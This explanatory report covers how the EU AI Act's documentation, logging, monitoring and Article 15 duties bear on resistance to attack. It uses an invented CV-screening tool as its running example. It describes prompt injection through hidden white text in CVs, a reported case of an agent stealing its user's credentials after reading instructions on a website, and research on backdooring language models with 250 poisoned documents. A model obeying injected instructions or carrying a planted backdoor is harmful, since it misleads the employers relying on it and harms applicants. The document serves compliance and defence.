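# Technical documentation, record-keeping and post-market monitoring under the EU AI Act as evidence of resistance to attack

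## What the Act requires, of whom and from when

The Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists 2 August 2028 as the last main milestone. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as hiring tools, credit scorers and some medical devices. Most other AI software is subject to light duties or none.

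A company that sells a high-risk system must document how it built and tested the system, make the system keep automatic records while it runs, and keep collecting data about it after release. Security is one purpose of these duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, lists "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties" among the risks that the high-risk requirements address (recital 37, one of the numbered explanations that open the regulation). An outsider judging whether a system can withstand deliberate attempts to make it fail will mostly have to rely on the company's own records.

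### High-risk systems and who answers for them

Article 6 defines high-risk systems in two ways. The first, in Article 6(1), covers AI in regulated products. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if one of these laws requires an outside body to assess a product and the system is either that product or a safety component of it. The 2026 amendment narrowed this category. Software that only adds convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. The amendment also moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, which includes cars and aircraft. For products in Section B, the Act's duties apply to manufacturers only through the sector's own laws.

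Article 6(2) applies to systems according to their use. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the eight areas in Annex III as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, gives "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example under employment. A provider can argue under Article 6(3) that its system poses no significant risk despite being on the list, but must then document that assessment and register the system. It cannot argue this for a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically processes personal data to evaluate them, as software that ranks job applicants clearly does.

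Most of the duties fall on the provider. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that Article 3 defines the provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether for money or free. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, except for private, non-professional use. An employer that buys a hiring tool, for example, is a deployer. It must follow the instructions, monitor the system and tell the provider about problems, but it does not have to write the technical documentation.

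These roles can shift. An employer that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants has changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one, so under Article 25 the employer becomes the provider and is responsible for the technical documentation. The original supplier must then help with documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its product was not to be turned into a high-risk system. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, reprints the amended wording in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

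### Broad requirements, standards and an assessment

The Act borrows its method from EU product safety law. The legislators set out the requirements in general terms, here in Articles 8 to 15, which make up Section 2 of Chapter III. For example, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the Act gives no figure. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC then work out the detail at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has published the reference of such a standard, it is a *harmonised standard*, and a provider that follows it gets a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that the authorities assume the system meets the requirements the standard covers. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow one must itself show that its system meets the requirements.

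Nearly every provider is now in that position. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service last updated in October 2026, describes the delay. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and the next one in August 2025. One standard, on quality management in companies that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026. The others were still in development.

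Before sale, a system must undergo a *conformity assessment*, the process of demonstrating that it fulfils the Section 2 requirements. For some products, this is done by a *notified body*, an outside organisation with official authority to carry out these assessments. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can require a notified body. The provider of a hiring tool assesses its own system, signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark, so employers may start using the tool before anyone outside the provider has read the technical file.

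### The duties and how they connect

Article 9 requires a risk management system, a process that continues throughout the product's life. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimates how likely and how severe they are, takes measures against them and tests whether the measures work. It repeats these steps as new information comes in. The data rules, documentation, logs and monitoring either supply information to this process or record its results.

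Article 10 covers three kinds of data: training data, which set the model's learnable parameters; validation data, which developers use to tune the training; and testing data, which they hold back for an independent check before release. The provider must be able to explain where the data came from and how it prepared them, and must look for biases and gaps. Any gap it finds goes into the Article 9 risk assessment, and the description of the data goes into the technical documentation. If a system involves no training, these rules apply only to the testing data.

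Under Article 11, the provider must draw up the technical documentation before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the file to demonstrate that the system complies and to give authorities and notified bodies, "in a clear and comprehensive form", the information they need to assess compliance. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, from a general description through the test results to the monitoring plan. The file therefore combines what the provider produced under Articles 9 and 10 with commitments about what it will do after release. Since the 2026 amendment, small and medium-sized firms, and those in the next size category, may provide the Annex IV information in a simplified manner, on a form that the Commission has yet to establish.

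Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs are meant to help identify situations in which the system may present a risk, support post-market monitoring, and let deployers monitor how the system operates. If a provider does not build in the ability to record an event, it cannot recover that record later when someone asks what happened.

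Article 72 covers post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects and reviews experience from a system in use to identify any need for corrective action. The provider gathers data from deployers and other sources throughout the system's lifetime and uses them to "evaluate the continuous compliance" of the system with Section 2 (Future of Life Institute, *Chapter IX*, a copy of the original text). Article 9 requires the provider to evaluate risks that emerge from these data as part of risk management. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. The Commission was originally required to impose a binding template for the plan by February 2026, but the amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

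Post-market monitoring is covered by Article 72 of the Act, but it was Article 61 in the Commission's 2021 proposal, and many papers from 2021 to 2023 cite it by that number. The number changed because Parliament and Council added articles during the negotiations. Article 61 now covers the informed consent of people who take part in real-world tests of AI systems. Articles 9 to 12 and Annex IV kept their numbers.

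### The dates, and systems already on sale

All these duties were to bind providers of Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements and most of the provider's obligations. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, sixteen months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the products of Annex I, a year later. The reasons given in Recital 40 are the late standards and the slow set-up of national authorities.

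Systems that are already on the market when their date arrives get more than a delay. Under Article 111(2) the Act applies to their operators only if the systems undergo "significant changes in their designs" from that date on. Recital 39 of the European Union's amending regulation makes clear that what matters is when the first unit of a given "type and model" went on sale. A company that lawfully sells its first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore go on selling further copies in 2029 without a technical file, provided that it leaves the design alone. (Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

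Under recital 39, the exemption lasts while the design "remains unchanged", but a few lines later the recital provides that only a "significant" change ends it. Recital 177 of the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. That test is hard to apply to an older system, which never had a conformity assessment. Replacing the underlying language model would presumably count as a substantial modification. It is less clear whether adding a filter against a newly discovered attack would, and that uncertainty could perversely make a provider hesitate to add one.

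### Does post-market monitoring apply already?

On the letter of the text, the post-market monitoring duty in Article 72 applies from 2 August 2026. Article 113, as consolidated in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, applies the whole Act from that date, with exceptions. The exception for high-risk systems covers only Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, and Article 72 is in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI*, an entry in a tracker of technology regulation, reaches the same conclusion and describes it as bringing the duty forward for AI in the products of Annex I, Section A. The old Article 113 had delayed that product category and its "corresponding obligations" until August 2027, and the new wording drops that phrase. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 had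 already limited the delay to those three sections.

The post-market monitoring duty in Article 72 has almost no practical effect yet. It applies to providers of high-risk systems, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1, which does not yet apply. Section 2, which contains the requirements that providers would monitor their systems against, does not yet apply either. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, which nobody has to draw up until December 2027 at the earliest.

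Article 111(2) supports the same conclusion more strongly, because it exempts older systems from "this Regulation" as a whole, including Article 72. Every system on sale today will count as an older system when the date for its category arrives. The exemption depends on "the date of application of Chapter III", which is better read as the new date for each category. Recital 39 refers to the date on which the "relevant provisions" apply, and *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, also reads the clause this way. The wording leaves room to argue for an earlier date, since Section 4 of the chapter, on notified bodies, has applied since August 2025 and Section 5, on standards and conformity assessment, since August 2026. Article 72 therefore formally applies but, on the better reading, has no practical effect until 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

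### Adversarial robustness, and an invented example

*Adversarial robustness* is how well a system keeps working as intended when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. A spam filter may cope well with ordinary typing errors, but a spammer may still get past it by sending himself fifty spellings of "free money", seeing which one the filter lets through and mailing that one to a million people. The filter's error rate on normal mail predicts very little about how it will perform against him, because he searches for its errors. Article 15 requires resilience to both ordinary errors and deliberate attacks.

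An invented example shows how the duties apply. A software firm of sixty people licenses a large language model from a bigger AI developer and fine-tunes it, training it further on past job applications and the decisions recruiters made on them. The resulting system reads a job advert and a CV, scores the applicant out of 100 with a few lines of reasons, and sorts the applications by score. Employers buy it as an online service. A recruiter with 400 applications might read only the top 30. The firm plans its first sale for early 2028, after the Annex III date, so the exemption for older systems does not apply.

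The software firm is the provider and each employer is a deployer. The developer of the language model supplies a component, and Article 25(4) requires the developer and the firm to agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs to comply. The applicants write the text that the system processes but have no duties under the Act.

Suppose one of the applicants adds a line to her CV, in white letters on a white background, instructing the model to rate her as an outstanding match. The recruiter who opens the document sees nothing odd. The software extracts text regardless of colour and passes the line to the model with the rest of the CV, and the model may follow it. Planting instructions in material that a model is only supposed to process is called *prompt injection*. If it works, she moves into the top 30 and an honest applicant drops to 31st, and neither the employer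 nor that applicant has any way of noticing.

Suppose that in March 2028 a recruiter complains that the top-ranked candidate for an accounting job has never worked in accounting. The complaint is post-market monitoring data. The provider checks the log entry for that CV, finds the hidden line, adds the technique to its Article 9 risk assessment, tests a fix and updates the technical file. If the provider designed its logs to keep the score but discard the text that produced it, it cannot find the hidden line or take the steps that follow.

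## What the Act asks for on resistance to attack

Before testing the hiring tool, its provider needs to know how much resistance to attack the law requires. The rule is in Article 15, which divides what machine-learning researchers call robustness between two differently worded paragraphs.

### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires a system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects" throughout its lifecycle.

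Paragraph 2 requires the Commission, not providers, to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, together with bodies such as metrology institutes, which maintain standards of measurement. It sets no deadline. It mentions accuracy and robustness but not cybersecurity, so a benchmark for resistance to attack would have to fall under "any other relevant performance metrics".

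Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. It doesn't mention attacks, but Article 13 requires the instructions to give the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested for, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's software and compliance teams to turn Articles 9 to 15 into a checklist for recruitment software built on another company's model. One item on the checklist is whether the instructions explain the provider's difficulties in defining metrics for robustness and cybersecurity.

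Paragraph 4 covers accidental failures. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" against errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings. In the hiring tool, one such error could be the text extractor scrambling a two-column CV. The paragraph suggests backups and fail-safe plans, which here might mean passing an unreadable CV to a recruiter instead of scoring it zero. Systems that keep learning after release must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become later inputs.

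Paragraph 5 deals with people who want the system to go wrong. Systems must be "resilient" when "unauthorised third parties" try to exploit vulnerabilities in order to change what a system does, what it produces or how well it works. The provider's technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures against a list of attacks:

- *Data poisoning* is tampering with the training data, for example by slipping fabricated applications into the set used for fine-tuning.
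- *Model poisoning* is tampering with a pre-trained component, such as the language model that the firm licenses.
- *Adversarial examples*, also called model evasion, are inputs that someone designs to make the model err. The white text in the CV belongs here.
- *Confidentiality attacks* try to extract information, such as the details of past applicants whose CVs were in the training data.

The list ends with "model flaws", which the Act does not explain. The measures must cover detection and response as well as prevention, so a filter that blocks hidden text but keeps no record of it would meet only part of the requirement.

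### What researchers call robustness is mostly cybersecurity

Researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both accidents and deliberate attacks, and add "adversarial" when they mean attacks. The Act uses the word for accidents only. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025), the closest reading of these provisions so far, matches accidental disturbances to paragraph 4 of Article 15 and deliberate ones to paragraph 5. On that reading, adversarial robustness legally falls under cybersecurity.

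The recitals treat robustness and cybersecurity separately. Recital 75 describes robustness in terms of "errors, faults, inconsistencies, unexpected situations", while recital 76 puts data poisoning and adversarial attacks under cybersecurity. The Commission also requested separate standards for the two subjects.

Paragraph 4 could also be read to include attacks, because it covers errors that arise from the system's "interaction with natural persons", and a hostile applicant is a natural person. A successful attack would then be a robustness failure as well. This seems the weaker reading, since it would leave paragraph 5 with little to cover. The boundary between the two paragraphs does blur in practice, though, because intent is often invisible. For example, an applicant might use a free CV template without knowing that its author has hidden an instruction in it. The template's author has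 attacked the system, but from the applicant's side it looks like an accident.

The difference affects which defences count. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis of how the Act applies to AI systems that act on their own, criticises paragraph 4 for treating robustness mainly as a matter of technical faults, to be solved by redundancy and fail-safes. Redundancy works when components fail independently. A second copy of the same language model will very probably follow the same hidden instruction, so a backup that is excellent evidence under paragraph 4 may be no evidence at all under paragraph 5.

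### Unclear words

Nolte, Rateike and Finck point out that paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", while paragraph 5 requires them to be "resilient". Taken literally, either could be the stricter duty. Paragraph 5 makes no allowance for what is possible, so a provider whose tool follows one hidden instruction in a thousand might be in breach even if nobody knows how to do better. Or paragraph 4 could be stricter because it demands the best achievable result, whereas a decent defence would be enough to make a system "resilient".

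Neither reading fits the rest of the article well. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level of both robustness and cybersecurity, and paragraph 5 also requires technical solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. A duty of perfect resistance would also exclude language models from high-risk uses. The legislators are unlikely to have wanted that, since Article 25 regulates how suppliers of models help the providers who build on them. The difference in wording is therefore probably poor evidence of a difference in standard.

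Nolte, Rateike and Finck raise a second difficulty, which is that the Act places its duties on AI *systems*, while research on adversarial robustness mostly tests *models*. An experiment might show that a language model often follows instructions hidden in documents. That reveals little about a hiring tool that, before the model reads a CV, compares the text visible on the page with the text in the file and holds the CV back if they differ.

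This partly helps providers, since they can protect a weak model with other software. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), a brief from the Commission's in-house science service, expects standards to set security objectives mainly at system level, especially where fixes for weaknesses in a model or dataset are unlikely to work perfectly. But providers can't rely on published results for the base model, so they have to test their own tool by attacking it from end to end.

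The Act doesn't define "consistently" either. *Regulating AI Agents* finds no definition in current technical standards, and reports that assessors in practice measure how accuracy or robustness varies over time. Suppose that 2% of hidden-text attempts succeed at launch, and that 40% succeed a year later, after somebody posts a better phrasing online. The software hasn't changed, and it still scores honest CVs as well as it did at launch. Paragraph 1 requires consistency in cybersecurity as well as accuracy, so the better reading is that the system has not performed consistently. On that reading, a provider can fall out of compliance without changing its product, and a pre-launch test can't show that it still complies.

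Nolte, Rateike and Finck find the term "model flaws" unclear. Everything else on the list is an attack or a hostile input, and a flaw is neither. If the term covers any defect in a model, paragraph 5 covers much of what paragraph 4 already does. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), which breaks Articles 9 to 15 down into the risks they address, lists the item as "exploitation of model flaws", separately from model poisoning. This reading is sensible because it fits the opening of paragraph 5, which is about outsiders exploiting vulnerabilities, and leaves room for attacks that the legislators couldn't name in 2024. But it adds to the Act's wording, and a court might read "model flaws" differently.

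### How much resistance is "appropriate"

The Act sets no numerical threshold for resistance to attack, such as a maximum attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim). The required level of resistance has to come from Articles 8 and 9.

Article 8(1) requires compliance with Article 15 "taking into account" the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The intended purpose is whatever the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider therefore has some influence over the level it must reach. A tool for suggesting the order in which a recruiter reads every CV can tolerate more manipulation than one that rejects the bottom 370 out of 400 unread. (If the sales brochure promises the latter, a cautious sentence in the instructions won't help much.)

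How much the AI Act's reference to the state of the art demands is open to argument. Ludvigsen (2025), in *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, reads "appropriate" cybersecurity as weaker than a state-of-the-art standard and inconsistent with two other EU laws, the Cyber Resilience Act and the NIS2 Directive on the security of essential services. That reading leaves out Article 8(1), which requires compliance "taking into account" the state of the art. The AI Act also differs less from the other two laws than Ludvigsen suggests, because both require a level of security "appropriate" to the risks. Ludvigsen is partly right, though, because "taking into account" makes the state of the art a factor to weigh and not a minimum.

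The state of the art may also be weak. In 2024 the law firm Lewis Silkin noted that the Act does little to explain the attacks it lists or what would be appropriate against them, and referred providers to a report by NIST, the US standards institute. The report called existing defences "incomplete at best". A provider selling in 2028 will have to look at the defences available then, but should not assume that any of them is complete.

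Article 9 adds the idea of *residual risk*, the risk left after the provider has taken its measures. The provider must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. Article 9 also requires tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand, so there must be a numerical threshold, but the provider chooses it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 400 people apply for a job, 20 of them hide instructions in their CVs, and the provider has set its threshold at a success rate of 2%. At that rate, an average of 0.4 attempts per vacancy will succeed. If each success pushes one honest applicant out of the top 30, then across 1,000 vacancies a year, 400 people lose the chance to have their CVs read. In judging whether this is acceptable, the provider might compare it with the number of good candidates whom tired recruiters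 overlook anyway, or it might conclude that a check for invisible text costs almost nothing and that 2% is far too high. The phrase "as far as technically feasible" favours the second view. Either way, the provider can't defend the 2% as a figure from the Act.

Further guidance is scarce. The Joint Research Centre warned in its brief that standards may not be able to prescribe, for every system, how to measure robustness or which security measures to take. The standard on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, is still in development. Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, again without a deadline. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk and leave the requirements to other guidelines "in the future".

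### The applicant, the employer and the recruiter's cousin

The Act doesn't define "unauthorised third party", so it is unclear whether the phrase covers the applicant with the white text. She is plainly a third party to the contract between the firm and the employer. Whether she is "unauthorised" is harder to decide, because the employer invited her to upload a CV and she didn't break into anything. She has permission to submit input but not to change how the system scores people, so the answer depends on which kind of permission the word refers to.

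The second meaning is much better. Paragraph 5 lists inputs designed to make a model err, and such inputs usually arrive through a channel open to anyone, as a spammer's emails do. If the rule excluded everyone with permission to submit input, that item would cover almost nothing. Recital 76 supports this reading, since it refers to "malicious" third parties where Article 15 refers to "unauthorised" ones. (The definition of "third party" in EU data protection law does not help here, because it excludes the person whose data someone is processing and so would exclude the applicant.) *Regulating AI Agents* describes a similar case, in which attackers hid instructions on a website, and Google's Antigravity agent read them and stole its own user's credentials and code. Nobody needs permission to put text on a website, but few people would hesitate to call this an attack.

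It is less clear where attack begins. Another applicant copies every skill from the job advert into her CV, in ordinary black type, because she has heard that the software rewards matching words. Like the applicant with the white text, she wants to change her score, and if the model overvalues repeated words, she is exploiting a weakness in it. Yet career advisers have recommended this for years, and the recruiter can see what she did. The Act does not distinguish between the two applicants. A provider has to decide what counts as an attack, and would do well to record that decision, since its attack success rate depends on it.

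An employer might also manipulate its own system, for example by adding a sentence to the job advert that tells the model to mark down anyone with a career gap. Paragraph 5 doesn't naturally cover this, because the employer is the provider's customer and is authorised to use the tool. Article 9 does, because it requires the provider to assess the risks of *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, meaning use outside the intended purpose that can result from predictable human behaviour. If the employer substantially modifies the system, it becomes the provider under Article 25. The manipulation may also break discrimination law, which is primarily the employer's responsibility.

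The hardest case to classify is a recruiter who manipulates the score to favour a cousin. She works for the deployer and has a valid login, so she hardly fits the term "third party", though nobody authorised the manipulation. Security specialists treat such insiders as ordinary attackers. A careful provider would test for this manipulation under paragraph 5 and also list it as a risk under Article 9, which takes little extra work and avoids having to guess whether a court would treat her as a third party.

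### Compliance through the Cyber Resilience Act

A provider can also meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/2847), which sets security requirements for products with digital elements, from routers to office software. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act added Article 42(3), reprinted by the Future of Life Institute, which requires authorities to treat a high-risk system as complying with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it falls within the Cyber Resilience Act and fulfils the conditions in Article 12(1) of that Act. Article 12(1) already contained this rule, so the amendment mostly put it where AI providers will look for it. According to the law firm Hannes Snellman, Article 12 applies from 11 December 2027, nine days after the high-risk rules start for hiring tools.

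The split between robustness and cybersecurity has its largest practical effect here. Future of Life Institute's *Recital 77*, from the AI Act, leaves the requirements on accuracy and robustness untouched, so the provider must still show that scrambled CVs don't disrupt the tool. The route can replace only the proof of resistance to deliberate attack. If paragraph 4 is read as covering attacks too, the provider would still have to supply some of that proof.

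Article 12(1), as Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024) reproduces it, sets three conditions. The product must meet the security requirements in Part I of Annex I, such as secure default settings. The manufacturer's procedures for handling vulnerabilities must meet Part II. The declaration of conformity must demonstrate that the product achieves the level of protection that Article 15 of the AI Act requires.

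The condition about the declaration makes the route partly circular, since a provider can skip separate proof under Article 15 only by demonstrating what Article 15 requires. Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act contains nothing specific to machine learning, and a provider could work through it item by item without considering that a dataset might be poisoned. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, therefore overstates what the annex covers when it summarises the rule as satisfied once a product complies with Parts I and II, and when it concludes that the Cyber Resilience Act gives technical content to the AI Act's open term "cybersecurity".

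This route still calls for evidence on poisoning and adversarial examples. Besides the condition about the declaration, under recital 51 of the Cyber Resilience Act the manufacturer's risk assessment should take into account "AI specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning or adversarial attacks". The legal demand is weak, though, because a recital guides interpretation but creates no duty by itself, and a declaration of conformity is a short formal document that states compliance more than it demonstrates it. The evidence has to be in the documentation behind the declaration. Article 12(2) of the Cyber Resilience Act keeps the AI Act's own assessment procedure, so for a hiring tool the firm still checks that evidence itself.

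The Cyber Resilience Act may be stricter in one respect. Under recital 54, manufacturers should release products without "known exploitable vulnerabilities". Prompt injection is a known weakness of language models, and white text in a CV is a very practical way to exploit it. Where a requirement can't apply to a product, the manufacturer may justify this under recital 55 and address the risk by other means, for instance by limiting the product to trusted environments, but that option doesn't suit a tool whose purpose is to read documents from strangers.

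The software firm may not be able to use this route. A product with digital elements, as defined on Springlex, is a software or hardware product together with its "remote data processing solutions". If the firm sells a plug-in that employers install in their recruitment software, the plug-in and the remote scoring service behind it probably qualify. If employers use the tool only in a browser, it is probably a pure online service outside the Cyber Resilience Act, and the firm must prove the tool's resistance to attack directly under Article 15(5).

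## Recording where the data and the base model came from

Two of the attacks listed in Article 15(5), data poisoning and model poisoning, can be complete before the software firm has anything to test. An attacker tampers with the past applications or the language model, and the firm then builds a tool that works normally until the attacker wants it to fail. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that testing the finished tool is a poor way to detect this tampering. Much of the evidence therefore has to be records of where the data and the model came from and who could have changed them.

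### What Article 10 requires

According to the marked-up text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, the 2026 amendment changed only paragraphs 1, 5 and 6, mainly to move the rules on using sensitive personal data to detect bias into a new Article 4a. Paragraph 2 still lists eight matters that a provider's data practices must cover, and paragraphs 3 and 4 still set quality criteria such as relevance and completeness. None of these provisions mentions poisoning or attackers, so a provider could comply with all of them without asking who might have tampered with the data. The records a provider keeps to show compliance can still help against poisoning if they are detailed enough.

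Item (b) of paragraph 2 covers how the provider collected the data and where they came from. Suppose the firm fine-tunes its tool on 500,000 past applications from customers and job boards. Nobody could judge exposure to poisoning from an entry such as "Historical applications, 2019 to 2026", though it might pass as a statement of origin. A better record lists each batch with its supplier, the date and route of delivery, the people who could edit it on the way, and a digital fingerprint of the file as it arrived. A reader can then work out who had the opportunity to tamper with the data. For a hiring tool, many people did, because strangers wrote every CV, and some may have hidden text in theirs years ago to fool other companies' software.

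Item (c) covers preparation, including labelling and cleaning, and the EU AI Act's *Recital 67* extends the quality criteria to labels. The labels here are recruiters' decisions to invite or reject an applicant. Anyone with write access to the recruitment database could change those decisions without touching any CV, so the record should name the accounts that could alter labels and note any bulk changes. It should also describe the cleaning, because if the firm strips invisible text from the old CVs but the live tool doesn't strip it from new ones, the firm's data will contain no trace of an attack that the live tool will be exposed to.

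Item (d) requires the provider to formulate its assumptions about what the data measure and represent. The firm assumes that a recruiter's decision reflects the applicant's suitability and that the text in the file is the text the recruiter saw. White text makes the second assumption false, because it is in the file but the recruiter can't see it. Few developers would think to write that assumption down, but a tester who reads it knows what to attack.

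Items (a) and (e) cover design choices and the availability, quantity and suitability of the data, so the firm can use them to explain why it chose a source that anyone can write to when it had a smaller, better-controlled one. Needing more data is a reasonable explanation on quality grounds, but more data gives little protection against poisoning.

Under items (f) and (g), the provider must look for harmful biases and take measures against them. A bias audit can catch poisoning by accident if the attacker wanted to favour or exclude a group. But audits usually compare averages, and 250 altered decisions among 500,000 can shift the overall invitation rate by at most 0.05 percentage points. If all 250 concerned a group of 5,000 applicants, that group's rate could shift by up to five points, which an audit of the group would probably find. The provider should keep the results of its audits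 because it may be unable to repeat them. Article 4a, which the Future of Life Institute reprints, requires providers to delete the sensitive data used for an audit once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

Item (h) is the strongest legal basis in Article 10 for addressing attacks. It requires the provider to identify data gaps or shortcomings "that prevent compliance with this Regulation", which includes compliance with Article 15. A batch of data of unknown origin is arguably such a shortcoming, and so is a test set with no hostile CVs. If the gaps section of a hiring tool's file discusses only under-represented age groups, its author probably read Article 10 without considering Article 15.

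A common format for this information is the *datasheet*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018 and which Annex IV mentions by name. It is a set of standard questions about why somebody created a data set, what is in it, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, and who maintains it. One question is whether the data set depends on outside resources, such as web pages, that may change over time. This matters for security because the owner of a linked page can replace its contents after somebody has checked it. A provider who wants to use a datasheet as evidence against poisoning has to add who could write to the data at each stage and what the integrity checks would have missed, because the standard questions cover neither.

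### Representative test data contain few attacks

Article 10(3) requires both training and testing data to be "sufficiently representative". This makes sense for measuring ordinary accuracy, but less so for measuring resistance to attack, because attacks are rare in past data and attackers choose what to try next.

Suppose one past applicant in 2,000 hid instructions in a CV. A representative test set of 10,000 CVs would then contain about five such attacks, all using techniques from the time they were submitted. If the tool scores 99% of the honest CVs correctly and fails on all five attacks, its overall accuracy is still 98.95%. That figure is correct and comes from a representative sample of past CVs, but it doesn't show that every attack succeeded.

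The provider needs a second, deliberately unrepresentative test set made up of attacks, and should report its results separately. Article 10 can be read to allow this. Under paragraph 3, data sets may meet the criteria individually or in combination, so the provider can use an attack set alongside a representative one. Paragraph 4 requires data sets to take account of the "behavioural" setting in which people will use the system, which surely includes the fact that applicants gain from fooling the software. No court has confirmed this reading, but it fits the text and lets Articles 10 and 15 work together.

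Test data can also contain poisoned records. Developers often set aside a random tenth of their data for testing. If 250 of the 500,000 applications have false labels, about 25 of those will end up in the test set. A tool that has learned to reproduce the false labels is marked correct on those 25, so the tampering very slightly raises its measured accuracy. To avoid this, the provider can take test data from a different source, with labels from different people, and record that it did so.

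### The draft standard on data sets

A European standard on the quality and governance of data sets, prEN 18284, is supposed to turn Article 10 into detailed requirements. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)*, it defines metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. These metrics closely follow the criteria of Article 10 and do not include resistance to tampering.

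*CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025), by the head of the working group responsible, outlines the June 2025 draft of the data standard. The draft had one clause on poisoned data and another on poisoned annotations, and both referred the reader to the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282. Another part covered the "semantic independence" of testing data, which should help when poison reaches both halves of a split data set. If the final text keeps this structure, a provider could follow the data standard closely and still need prEN 18282 for most of the guidance on poisoning.

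Like the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18284 is unfinished. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, still listed it as under development in July 2026, nearly two years after the project began. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final formal vote on a standard if the public enquiry on the draft goes well. Comments from the enquiry will then go into the next version, so an expert who objects during the enquiry that the poisoning clauses are too thin may have to wait for a second edition. The Commission will assess each standard it requested before the enquiry opens, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation.

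A published standard must pass another Commission review before it is listed in the Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In the meantime, providers can use a 2024 technical report, iTeh Standards' *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context*, which covers the data life cycle and includes quality checkpoints for collection and labelling. However, following the report creates no presumption of conformity.

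### How much poison is enough

Researchers used to assume that a poisoning attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, large models are fairly safe, because 0.1% of a huge data set is more text than most attackers could plant.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Larger models got proportionally more text, so the largest was trained on over twenty times as much as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They also trained the two smallest sizes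 on half and double the usual amount of clean text, and ran all 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

The poison was meant to create a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Here the model was meant to respond to the trigger with gibberish, which is harmless. The researchers gave each model 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the resulting text, a measure of how improbable it is. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably broken. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

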